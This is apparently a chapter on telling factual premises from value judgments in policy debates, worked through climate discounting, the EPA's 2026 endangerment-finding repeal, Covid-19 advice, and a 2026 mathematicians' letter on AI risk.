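- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference. It sets how much less a person's well-being counts for each year that it lies in the future, just because it is later.
- η (eta) is the elasticity of marginal utility. It sets how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it matters a quarter as much.
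- g is the growth rate of consumption per person.

The formula follows from these definitions. An extra dollar in t years counts e^(−δt) times as much as one today because it comes later, and (C_t/C_0)^(−η) times as much because people will then consume C_t instead of today's C_0. If consumption grows at a steady rate g, C_t/C_0 is e^(gt), and the two factors multiply to e^(−(δ+ηg)t). The dollar's value therefore shrinks at a rate of δ + ηg a year.

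The growth rate is an empirical forecast that can later be checked. The other two terms mostly express value judgments about how much later people count and how much it matters to spread consumption evenly between poorer and richer generations. A reader who sees only "r = 1.4%" can't tell how much of it comes from the forecast and how much from the value judgments.

Two famous economists added them up very differently. Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review for the British government, used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%. William Nordhaus of Yale used 1.5%, 2 and 2%. With yearly compounding, this is what they would pay today to prevent $1 million of damage in 100 years, together with what each would pay if they borrowed the other's growth forecast:

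| | δ | η | g | r | $1 million in 100 years is worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125,000 |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's growth | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

A project that costs $100,000 today and prevents that damage is a bargain by Stern's figures and a gross waste by Nordhaus's. The two rates are 4.1 percentage points apart. Replacing Stern's δ and η with Nordhaus's, at Stern's growth rate, accounts for 2.7 points, and the higher growth forecast adds the other 1.4. The split depends on the order, because η multiplies g: if the growth forecast changes first, it accounts for only 0.7 points. Either way, most of the gap comes from δ and η. (Nordhaus's rate falls over time as growth slows. With growth at 1.5%, the same δ and η give 4.5%,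 which is the long-term rate that Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, attribute to Nordhaus.)

Even δ, which looks like a pure value judgment, includes a forecast of existential catastrophe. Stern saw no reason to care less about people because they will be born later, so on that ground alone δ would have been zero. He set it at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that a disaster will wipe out humanity, leaving nobody to enjoy the benefits. That rate implies a nearly 10% chance of extinction per century.

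### Nordhaus's reply

In a 2007 review of Stern's work, Nordhaus argued that economists should choose δ and η so that the formula matches the returns people actually earn on their investments. On this view, the discount rate describes behavior, so the dispute is not between two moral outlooks, and an adviser who picks a lower rate on ethical grounds imposes a private morality on everyone else. He accused Stern of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

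The argument behind the insult is serious. If investments earn 5.5% a year, $4,700 invested today will grow to $1 million in a century, enough to compensate the victims in full. The $100,000 that the project costs would grow to about $21 million, so spending it on the project would leave future people poorer than investing it would.

This holds only if somebody sets the money aside, if generations of governments leave it alone, and if money can replace what the victims lose. Those are partly factual questions, and governments' record of leaving large funds alone for a century is not encouraging. Nordhaus's method also requires a value judgment. Market returns are facts, but they reflect the choices of people alive today, and mostly of those with money to invest. Using them to decide what we owe people who aren't born yet means assuming that those choices are the right guide. Many economists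 accept that assumption, but market data can't show that it is right.

Nordhaus also tested Stern's values with a hypothetical flaw in the climate that would lower consumption by 0.1% a year, starting in 2200 and lasting forever. With Stern's δ and η, people today should be willing to give up 56% of one year's consumption to remove it. Nordhaus thought this absurd, but someone who counts all generations equally might answer that a loss that never ends is large. The example helps readers see what accepting Stern's values would involve, though it doesn't refute them.

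Nordhaus then ran a sensitivity analysis, changing the settings of a climate and economic model. With Stern's near-zero δ, the best carbon tax for 2015 was about ten times as high as with Nordhaus's own figures. When Nordhaus kept that δ but raised η until the model matched market returns again, the tax fell almost to the level his own figures had given. The crux of their disagreement was therefore whether market returns should limit the choice of δ and η together, rather than just the value of δ.

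A high rate can also come from concern about inequality rather than indifference to future people. The economist Partha Dasgupta, in a 2007 commentary on Stern's review, accepted a δ of 0.1% but thought an η of 1 far too low, because it shows little concern for inequality. An η of 3 would raise Stern's rate from 1.4% to 4%, and a reader who saw only the 4% might have thought Dasgupta shared Nordhaus's views. But if future people will be richer than we are, a strong preference for equality counts against making sacrifices for them.

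### Asking about each part separately

By 2014 economists had argued about the overall discount rate for years without knowing how much they disagreed about each component. To find out, Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 scholars who had published on discounting in leading journals, and used the replies of 197. They asked each scholar for a growth forecast, values for δ and η, a risk-free interest rate and, separately, the discount rate they would recommend.

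| | Median | Mean | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2% to 5% |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% to 8% |
| Elasticity (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Recommended discount rate | 2% | 2.27% | 0% to 10% |

The experts disagreed especially widely about δ. The most common answer was zero, and 38% gave a figure no higher than Stern's 0.1%, but the average was more than ten times his. The IPCC had written in 2014 that there was "a broad consensus for a zero or near-zero pure rate of time preference", which Drupp and colleagues could not confirm. Policymakers who relied on that sentence would have mistaken a disputed value judgment for a settled one.

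The experts agreed much more on which rates were acceptable. More than three-quarters found a rate of 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. That range is still wide, since $1 million in 100 years is worth about $370,000 today at 1% and $52,000 at 3%. But the disagreement is far smaller than the one between Stern and Nordhaus.

About 80% of the experts also thought that both ethics and market returns should influence the rate, and on average they gave ethics 62% of the weight. An expert who relied only on market returns would be expected to recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than one who relied only on ethics. Most experts didn't simply apply Ramsey's formula. Putting their own answers into it gave an average of 3.48%, about 1.2 percentage points above what they recommended. Many explained that the simple formula leaves out things they cared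 about, such as uncertainty about growth and the rising value of nature as it becomes scarce.

Economists have no special training in ethics, so the same researchers put similar questions to philosophers. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support for 2% among them too. When they put the philosophers' views into an updated version of Nordhaus's model, the resulting climate policies were in line with the UN's targets. The sample was small (29 philosophers, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*). The agreement on 2% also hid important differences over how ethics should enter the calculation. One philosopher thought it acceptable, and sometimes required, to give more weight to people who are close to us.

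This kind of agreement is useful only as long as the facts don't change. Suppose one adviser uses a δ of 0 and an η of 1, and another uses a δ of 1% and an η of 0.5. With growth at 2%, both recommend a discount rate of 2%. If growth stops, the first adviser's rate falls to zero and the second's to 1%. The first would then pay the full $1 million today to prevent $1 million of damage in a century, and the second only $370,000. A government that had recorded only the 2% would not know why its advisers now disagreed. The question of how much future people should count in decisions about AI raises the same issue, over far longer periods.

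### Why more research can prolong a dispute

Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004) that more research often deepens policy disagreements instead of settling them. Nature is so complex that different disciplines can produce different findings about it, all of them sound. People with opposed values can therefore each find good science that supports their position, and new research gives both sides more of it. Politicians can also put off the argument about values by claiming that the facts are not yet in.

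One of Sarewitz's examples is a 2001 study in which two researchers reported that genes from genetically modified crops had reached native maize in Mexico. The study's critics tended to be molecular biologists, and its defenders ecologists. Neither group was being dishonest. Sarewitz argues that people trained to study genes and people trained to study ecosystems notice different things, and that these differences often go with different views about how much control over nature is desirable. More studies from both fields would not necessarily have brought the two groups closer to agreement. Sarewitz would have people argue about their goals first, through politics, and then ask scientists how to reach those goals.

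Discounting fits Sarewitz's account well. Even if economists could prove that growth will be 2%, a loss of $1 million in a century would be worth $125,000 today by Stern's values and $4,700 by Nordhaus's. The account fits the physical science of climate less well, because evidence did settle a dispute there. In 2001 the IPCC called it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and by 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. This refuted the objection of people who had opposed action because they doubted the cause. Research can also end a practical disagreement by moving a probability past everyone's threshold for acting. Sarewitz is most convincing where the disputed facts would not change anyone's decision, and one can find out whether they would by asking the parties before paying for a study.

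### The endangerment finding

In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) withdrew its official judgment that greenhouse gases are dangerous, without making any new finding about the climate. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, explains that the law requires the head of the EPA to regulate vehicle emissions that "in his judgment" contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Evidence can show what a gas does, but the law leaves the head of the EPA to judge how likely and how serious the harm must be to count as endangerment, and how large a share of the pollution counts as contributing.

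In 2009 the EPA decided that greenhouse gases met the test. It relied on large scientific assessments for the effects of warming, such as deaths in heat waves and rising seas. For the second half of the test, it found that American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. This measurement was lower than the agency would usually have required for a local pollutant, but the agency reasoned that every contributor to a global problem must do its part, which was a view about fairness and cooperation.

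The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed the finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency had proposed in 2025 to reject the earlier science as well, but it dropped that argument from the final rule, while noting that its head still had concerns about the science. The rule's main arguments are about what the law means, which neither climate scientists nor moral philosophers can settle. The EPA now reads the law as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and it holds that Congress would have to explicitly authorize anything as far-reaching as climate policy.

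Another EPA argument mixes fact and value. The EPA estimated that removing all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make the world about 0.037°C cooler in 2100, and it called this effect "de minimis", meaning too small to matter. It pointed out that measured global temperatures had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times as much. But this comparison shows that the effect would be hard to detect, not that it would be unimportant. Twenty-five sources of 4% each would account for all the world's emissions, and the same reasoning would apply to each of them. The EPA answers that it can regulate only American vehicles, and that trillions of dollars is too much to pay for such a small change. The second claim is a value judgment, and a reader can reject it while accepting the 0.037°C estimate.

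The EPA's cost-benefit analyses of its vehicle standards show how much the result depends on which effects are counted. According to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA estimated in 2024 that its newest standards would cut emissions by 8,225 million tons by 2055, and in 2026 that the repeal would add 8,300 million. These estimates are nearly the same, but the first analysis put the net benefit of the standards at about $2.3 trillion, while the second put the result of repealing them at anywhere from a loss of $180 billion to a gain of $920 billion. Some of the difference is factual, since the later analysis used new assumptions about tax credits and, in some scenarios, cheaper oil. But it also gave no dollar value to the effects on health and climate, which the EPA considered too uncertain. Leaving out an uncertain harm has the same effect as counting it as zero, and a range would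 have been more honest. The EPA stated that it did not base the repeal on this analysis.

Massachusetts, California and others challenged the repeal in a federal appeals court in March 2026. The repeal took effect in April, and the case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). In July many of the challengers asked the court to pause the case so that the EPA could redo the analysis behind the 0.037°C figure. They complained that the agency had replaced the analysis it had shown the public with one built on undisclosed methods and data. Menton (2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*) quotes their motion and dismisses it as trivial.

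## What "following the science" left out in the pandemic

In early 2020, governments had only weeks to decide what to do about Covid-19, and many told the public that they were "following the science". Science could help show how the virus spread, whom it killed and what would slow it down. But deciding how much schooling, income or freedom people should give up to prevent deaths also required a value judgment, and people who heard only the slogan might not notice that anyone had made one.

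| Decision | Questions for evidence | Questions of value |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | How much does it slow transmission? How many deaths does it prevent, and how many does it cause by delaying other medical care? | How far may the state limit one person's freedom to lower another person's risk? |
| Closing schools | How much do pupils spread the virus? How much learning do they lose? | How much lost schooling is worth an extra year of life for someone else? |
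| Vaccine priority | How does the risk of death vary with age and occupation? | Should the first doses save the most lives or the most years of life, or go to people whose work exposes them? |

Facts can sometimes make a disagreement about values irrelevant. Suppose 80-year-olds have 8 years left on average and 60-year-olds have 23. If 1,000 doses would save two 80-year-olds or one 60-year-old, vaccinating the older group saves more lives, but vaccinating the younger group saves more years of life (23 against 16). If the doses would save ten 80-year-olds, vaccinating the older group saves more lives and more years of life. The two aims stop conflicting once the older group's risk is about three times the younger group's. Covid-19's death rate rose so steeply with age that officials could often put the oldest first without deciding which aim was right.

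At times, British shops, pubs and hairdressers opened before schools, according to BBC News. Many American states also reopened bars and restaurants before schools, a choice that many public health experts decried, according to *Reflections and Revisionism*, a 2026 essay in the *Michigan Law Review*. Governments could have chosen the opposite order with the same infection figures.

### What British ministers asked their scientists

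Britain's main source of scientific advice was the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which first met about the virus on 22 January 2020. It gave scientific advice and did not make policy, as Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, explains. (Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, and this is its report on how the country's four governments made decisions.)

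Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the inquiry that a conversation with England's chief medical officer on 28 February had shown the limits of "following the science". He said many decisions would involve moral and political dilemmas that only elected politicians could resolve. Yet the government used some version of the phrase at 15 of its 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April.

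SAGE's scientists often did not know what the politicians wanted to achieve. John Edmunds, who worked on the models, told the inquiry that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because it was unclear whether they were politically acceptable. The modelers were guessing at ministers' values, so ministers lacked facts that might have changed their minds. In Wales, an adviser who asked about the strategy learned only that the aim was to reduce "harm or harms", which was little help when reducing one harm meant increasing another.

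Weighing infections against jobs was outside SAGE's role, and the government set up no equivalent group for economics. Officials discussed one in June 2020 but thought the Treasury could do the work. The Treasury had no estimate of the cost of a lockdown or of going without one. That September, a briefing paper for the chancellor, the finance minister, advised him to "push back strongly" against a short lockdown. It called the economic effects "catastrophic" but did not examine those of going without a lockdown. In October, Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". BBC News notes that there was also no formal way to assess harm to education or mental health.

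Some of the advice looked more certain than it was. SAGE's minutes recorded a consensus, left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the group was. In autumn 2020, modelers drafted "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which describe the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. The government used them in public to help justify a second lockdown. Newspapers and politicians then attacked the modelers because their "predictions" had not come true, although the scenarios did not forecast what would happen with countermeasures in place.

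Hallett concluded that the slogan blurred the line between advice and policy, made ministers less accountable and might have contributed to the abuse of scientists. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, saw no problem, because politicians considered the advice and then decided. That may be what happened in private, but the public could not tell from the slogan what else the politicians had considered. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, was clearer on 23 April 2020, when she told the public that the science would "never be exact" and that her government would also have to make careful judgments.

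The inquiry's own verdict combines facts and values. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives an empirical estimate, based on modeling, that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Hallett also rejects the criticism that governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March, arguing that there would otherwise have been "an unacceptable loss of life". "Unacceptable" is a value judgment, though most people would probably share it.

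Hallett considers harms other than deaths, and faults the four governments for paying too little attention to what closing schools would do to children. She also finds that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. If so, acting sooner would have been better both for people who cared most about saving lives and for those who cared most about liberty.

### Why scientists should not simply take charge

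Even when ministers asked a clear question, scientists could not always keep values out of the answer. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of models that predict the effect of restrictions. Modelers had to guess how many people would follow the rules, with little evidence about how the British behave in a pandemic. According to the essay, such guesses often depend on whether the modeler thinks it worse to overestimate or underestimate the effect of the restrictions, which is a form of inductive risk.

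Suppose the evidence fits any level of compliance between 50% and 80%, and hospitals will overflow if compliance is below 65%. A modeler who most fears full hospitals may assume 50%, and one who most fears needless closures may assume 80%. A minister who sees only one result will be told either that hospitals will overflow or that they won't. The modelers could instead report both results and the 65% threshold, and let the minister decide which mistake to risk.

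The essay argues that if scientists can bring in their own values while seeming only to report facts, that is a reason for more democratic control over those values, not for letting scientists decide policy. Facts and values are still distinct, even when they are entangled. We need the distinction to say that science contains values at all, just as we need to tell jam from dough to talk about jam doughnuts.

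The essay also answers a more attractive defense of the slogan, that politicians should do what epidemiologists say because everyone wants to end the pandemic. People also wanted to see their families, keep their jobs and get treatment for other illnesses. The defense compares epidemiologists to a friend who knows the area and is helping you drive to a hotel. When the friend says "turn left", it would be odd to reply that you want only the facts, because you both want to reach the hotel. But the epidemiologists were much less sure of their advice. If your friend is guessing and there are wolves nearby, you have to decide how bad a wrong turn would be.

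Angner found a similar confusion in Sweden. In September 2020, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences convened a group of eight professors, all from medicine or the biomedical sciences. The academy wanted a "scientific focus" and left economic consequences out of the group's brief. In its final report of November 2021, the group nevertheless said that masks should have been made compulsory early on in all indoor places outside the home. Angner argues that evidence about masks can't establish that conclusion on its own.

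Angner thinks that stating the values would have strengthened the case for masks, since the burden of a mask rule is small for most people and fairly evenly spread, and the rule hardly limits how they live. Stating the values makes a lockdown harder to defend, because staying at home is much harder in a cramped apartment or with a violent partner than in a house with a garden.

The economist Tim Brennan, in The Regulatory Review's *To End Science Denial, Admit That Policymaking Is Not All Science*, supports mask rules but accepts that many people see them as an affront to liberty rather than a small imposition. Brennan argues that telling those people that science alone requires masks leaves them no way to object except to reject the science. The 2°C climate target carried the same risk. Brennan does not measure how often people reject the science for this reason.

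### Two open letters

In October 2020, two groups of scientists published rival open letters. The Great Barrington Declaration, by Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff, proposed that people at very low risk of dying should live normally and build up immunity by catching the virus, while society gave better protection to those at high risk. Its core sentence, which Science-Based Medicine quotes with hostile comments, calls this "the most compassionate approach". The John Snow Memorandum, which appeared in the medical journal *The Lancet*, called for controlling the virus until vaccines arrived. Its title begins with "Scientific consensus" and ends with "we need to act now". Both letters ran facts and values together, but it is possible to separate the main premises:

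| | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: immunity | Enough people will become immune to protect the rest | Nobody knows that immunity will last, so epidemics may keep returning |
| Fact: protection | Society can protect people at high risk while the virus spreads among others | So many people are at high risk that isolating them is impossible in practice |
| Fact: restrictions | Lockdowns do severe and lasting damage to health and education | Restrictions do harm, but controlling the virus is the best way to protect the economy too |
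| Value | Young people and workers should not bear such heavy losses to reduce a risk that falls mainly on others | It is wrong to isolate large groups for long periods, or to let a dangerous disease spread when society could control it |

Much of the dispute was about feasibility. *Reflections and Revisionism* cites an estimate that more than 176 million Americans, over half the population, had at least one condition that put them at high risk. The declaration made a few suggestions, such as delivering groceries to retired people, but a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics, Policy, and Public Health* complains that it "offered no concrete plans". Deaths also continued long after governments had lifted nearly all restrictions, which is evidence against herd immunity being quickly achievable. This evidence doesn't settle the value judgment about how much schooling a child should lose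 to protect someone else.

Other critics objected to the declaration's values, saying it abandoned solidarity with vulnerable people. Opponents could find out which objection mattered to them by asking whether they would accept the plan if it could protect everyone at high risk. If they would, their objection depends on whether the plan is feasible. Those who would still reject it, perhaps because old people would have to shut themselves away so that the young could go out, disagree about values, and no study of shielding will resolve that. Supporters could ask whether they would still want the plan if shielding failed and many more people died.

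### Macedo and Lee's criticism

The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue in their 2025 book *In Covid's Wake* that American experts and officials handled both the facts and the values badly. In their lead essay for Boston Review's *How Did We Fare on COVID-19?*, they conclude that officials were not truthful and open about uncertainty, that the country did not weigh the costs of closing schools, businesses and places of worship, and that it has not properly examined its performance since.

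Part of the complaint is that experts treated disputed claims as settled. Macedo told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that a 2023 medical journal article on misinformation by doctors had counted as misinformation some claims that were true or at least arguable, such as concerns about the harms of masking children. *Reflections and Revisionism* criticizes the book as one-sided, but also expresses concern that Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, two leading health officials, tried to quell debate about the Great Barrington Declaration.

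Macedo and Lee's factual claim is that nobody has shown that restrictions reduced overall deaths. They do not say that restrictions achieved nothing, so their claim is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. After adjusting for differences such as age and obesity, they found no sign that American states with stricter rules had lower mortality before vaccines arrived. They also cite a 2024 study by Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel, who ran nearly 100,000 statistical models on data from 181 countries and found no definitive pattern.

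The physician Adam Gaffney replies in Boston Review that such effects are hard to measure because places differed so much in their outbreaks, health care and density. If so, failing to find a benefit is only weak evidence that there was none. Weitz argues in *Revisionism in the Wake of Covid* that lower infection rates in 2020 kept people alive until they could be vaccinated, and that the lower rates and the vaccines together probably saved a million or more American lives. Macedo and Lee answer that slower transmission does not prove that fewer people ultimately died.

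More evidence could narrow that disagreement, but whether "unproven" is a reason to reject a policy also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In March 2020, a government that feared a catastrophe could reasonably close schools for a few weeks on weak evidence. A year-long closure does far more harm if it turns out to be useless, so justifying it takes a higher probability of benefit. The evidence also changed. Macedo and Lee point out that by 17 May 2020, pupils in 22 European countries had been back for three to four weeks, and education ministers heard that there was no evidence of a significant rise in infections.

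In *How Did We Fare on COVID-19?*, the philosophers O'Connor and Weatherall (2025) concede that Macedo and Lee are persuasive about failures to use evidence and communicate it reliably, but they defend the political decisions by a different measure, how leaders fared in their next elections. Macedo and Lee object that one-sided news coverage had shaped what voters wanted. An election is also a rough measure because people vote on much besides school closures, but unlike mortality figures, it reflects the public's values. Gaffney adds that working-class people and people of color were more in favor of closing schools, partly because they feared a child would infect a sick parent or grandparent. This counts against Macedo and Lee's claim that professionals who could work from home pushed restrictions at the expense of the less well off.

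The need for speed and simplicity is the best practical excuse for what experts left unsaid. The estimate of 23,000 deaths shows how much harm a week's delay could do. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of England's deputy chief medical officers, told the UK inquiry that a prime minister who received a range of opinions would just ask which one to listen to. This supports quick decisions and clear instructions, but it does little to justify hiding the reasons. Unlike "following the science", which named no aim, Britain's slogan "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" gave people an instruction and two aims, including protecting the National Health Service, in seven words.

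### Warning signs in other fields

Some signs of a hidden value judgment are easy to spot in arguments about AI as well:

- **Evidence without a goal.** If a company says that the evidence requires it to release a model, ask what the release is meant to achieve.
- **Experts on only one kind of harm.** A panel of security researchers may estimate how a pause would affect cyberattacks and never consider the medicines it would delay.
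- **A scenario that turns into a forecast.** Researchers who model an AI system without safeguards have not predicted what it will do with them.
- **"Unproven" without a standard of proof.** Ask how strong the evidence would have to be, and whether the speaker would demand as much before accepting the opposite policy.
- **Disagreement treated as ignorance.** Ask whether the opponent disputes the figures or only the policy that they are supposed to justify.

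## Writing out the argument and its missing premises

Warning signs like these tell a reader that an argument probably hides a value judgment, but not which one. To find it, the reader has to write out the whole argument, including the parts its author left unsaid. This takes four steps:

1. Find the conclusion, and decide whether it is a prediction or a recommendation.
2. List the premises that the author states, with one claim on each line.
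3. Add the weakest premises that make the argument valid, meaning that the conclusion would have to be true if all the premises were.
4. Label each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or an evaluation.

The conclusion should be written out first, because a recommendation needs a value judgment among its premises and a prediction doesn't. AI Impacts, a research group, has written out ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk. One is roughly that humans dominate other animals because they are better at thinking and coordinating, so a species that was better still would come to dominate humans. AI will in effect be such a species, so AI will dominate humans. That conclusion is a prediction, and a critic can attack the argument without mentioning values, for example by pointing out that humans may owe their dominance to culture and stored knowledge rather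 than to individual intelligence. Anyone who argues that governments should prevent this outcome needs further premises, including that domination by AI would be bad.

The second step often means splitting a sentence into separate claims. "AI is advancing dangerously fast" makes one claim about speed and another about harm. "Even the people who build AI are worried" also goes on its own line, because it is a fact about those people and only indirect evidence of danger.

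In the third step, a "weaker" premise is one that commits the author to less. The premise "No benefit of faster AI development is worth a 10% chance of extinction" would complete the argument for a pause, but so would the weaker premise "Getting the benefits of AI a few years sooner is not worth a 10% chance of extinction". A critic who thinks of a benefit large enough to justify the risk has refuted only the stronger premise, which the argument doesn't need.

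The missing premise should be the weakest one that makes the argument valid and gives a reason, and that reason should apply to other cases too. The weakest premise that makes an argument valid is always "If the stated premises are true, then so is the conclusion", but it doesn't explain why the conclusion follows.

The labels in the fourth step show how someone could challenge each premise:

| Type | Example | One way to challenge it |
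|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Superintelligence" means AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks | Show that the author also uses the word in another sense |
| Present fact | AI models can solve research problems in mathematics | Test the models |
| Forecast | AI will surpass human mathematicians within a few years | Check how similar forecasts turned out |
| Causal claim | Public warnings make governments act sooner | Look for warnings that had no effect |
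| Evaluation | Earlier cures are not worth a 10% chance of extinction | Find a similar case that the author would judge differently |

Claims about the present, forecasts and causal claims are empirical premises, and an evaluation is a value judgment. A definition is a choice about how to use a word, though it can bring in a value judgment. The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied left about 40% of their definitions and value judgments unsaid, so those are the premises to look for first. Causal claims are also easy to miss, and almost every recommendation depends on the causal claim that the recommended act would achieve its aim.

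### A letter from 42 mathematicians

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians sent an *Open Letter to Paul Nurse*, the president of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. All were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Society, and they said that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. They wrote "to express our extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and about what it meant "for humanity and civilisation". A companion page, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), invited others to sign, and almost 200 researchers had done so by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026).

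The Ukrainian article *Mathematicians Speak of an Extraordinary Threat from AI* (Kovalenko, 2026) summarizes the signatories' reasoning. They cite OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that had occupied mathematicians for about 90 years. They say that models from OpenAI and Anthropic already perform like leading mathematicians in many areas and may well surpass people fairly soon. They therefore worry about cybersecurity, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation, where they also expect AI to improve quickly. They argue that if society recognizes the danger only when everyone can see the consequences, it will have lost the chance to respond in time. So they ask the Royal Society to publicly recognize an emergency and to use its authority to convince the government and the media. They propose neither a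 plan for regulating AI nor a moratorium.

The "extreme concern" is not the conclusion. It is a report of how the signatories feel, and nobody disputes it. The conclusion is the request to the Royal Society, which is a recommendation. One way to write out the argument for it is this:

| Premise | Type | Stated? | Can mathematicians vouch for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models have quickly reached the level of leading mathematicians in many areas | Present fact | Yes | Yes |
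| They may well surpass people in mathematics fairly soon | Forecast | Yes | Partly |
| Whatever makes AI improve quickly in mathematics will do the same in fields such as cybersecurity and biology | Causal claim | Partly | No |
| AI with such abilities will pose a serious risk of grave harm to humanity | Forecast | Partly | No |
| If society waits until the danger is obvious, it will be too late to act | Causal claim | Yes | No |
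| An emergency is a serious risk of grave harm that people can prevent only by acting soon | Definition | No | No more than anyone else |
| A public warning from the Royal Society would make timely action more likely | Causal claim | No | Partly, since they know the Society |
| The Society should warn the public of an emergency if its warning would help | Evaluation | No | No more than other members |

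The evaluation at the end is modest, and most people who accept everything above it will accept it too. The signatories do not need to believe that preventing extinction matters more than anything else, or that governments should pause AI. An opponent who objects that a pause would delay new medicines is answering an argument the signatories did not make. Most disagreement about this letter should be about facts. The exception is whether the risk is "serious", since people who agree on the probability of harm can still disagree about whether it is high enough to count, as Ana and Ben did.

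### What the signatories can vouch for

Mathematicians can judge whether a proof is correct and how hard it was to find. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls OpenAI's announcement "a milestone in the history of mathematics", while noting that mathematicians and AI models did the work together. The signatories' testimony is also more valuable because they are independent of the AI industry. Green (2026) points out in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype from the companies that sell it. Green presented the letter on the blog of the mathematician Terence Tao, who supported it but could not sign because of past work with the AI industry.

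Green goes further, however, and writes that mathematicians "can see independently, and very clearly, that we should be very worried". They can see that AI is improving quickly at mathematics. But the conclusion that everyone should be very worried depends on premises about weapons, disease and politics that nobody can check by reading proofs. It would have been clearer to write, "We can see for ourselves how quickly AI is improving at mathematics, and we think people should be very worried about where this leads."

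The step from mathematics to other fields is the weakest factual premise. Other mathematicians had criticized a similar step in June 2026, in a text called the Leiden Declaration. They warned that AI companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate and that their publicity can "misleadingly use specific mathematical tasks as metrics" for reasoning in general, according to The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). The Navier–Stokes result, which came three months later, is strong evidence that AI is good at mathematics but weaker evidence about anything else. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep whatever works. A model can test attacks on software in much the same way, so the signatories' step is fairly plausible for cybersecurity. It is less plausible for biology, where an experiment may take weeks.

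AI Impacts considers the best judges of the risk of catastrophe to be AI researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI risk, relevant social scientists and some others. These groups' median estimates of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, are often between 0.4% and 5%. But most of the groups have no proven skill at forecasting, and AI Impacts knows of none that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Mathematicians have no special authority on this question, and no other group has much.

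In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, "not because I am an expert" but because he was unsure how much to worry. He admits that until recently his own arguments against the risk were the kind that make people who have studied it roll their eyes. Still, he thinks mathematical training equips people to contribute. It should certainly help them find gaps in an argument, but it can't establish whether a premise about bioweapons is true.

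Mathematicians' views have a better claim to special weight when the value judgment is about mathematics itself. In the same month, 25 Fields medalists issued a separate declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). Mathematicians have thought more than most people about what makes mathematical research worth doing, although students and taxpayers also have a stake in it.

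On 29 October the Royal Society brought together more than 300 mathematicians and others. Number 10's blog post *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) quotes the Society's summary, which says they discussed new possibilities for mathematics and how people carry out, understand and share research. Luckhurst (2026) remarks in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that it is unclear whether a conference was the response the signatories had in mind. The topics in the summary all belong to the part of the letter on which mathematicians are experts. To decide whether there is an emergency, the Society would also have needed people who know about weapons, epidemics and the effects of public warnings.

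### Charity or completeness

Anyone who fills in an argument's missing premises has to choose between charity and completeness. Charity means adding only what the author would accept and making the argument as good as the author's words allow. A complete version includes every premise the conclusion depends on, even those the author may never have considered.

The table above is charitable to the mathematicians. A more complete version would add the premise that a warning would not do more harm than good. The Royal Society might lose the public's trust if it gave a warning and the danger never appeared. A warning might also convince some governments that AI is so powerful that they have to build it first. If either harm were large enough, someone could accept every premise in the table except the evaluation, because a warning can help and still not be worth giving.

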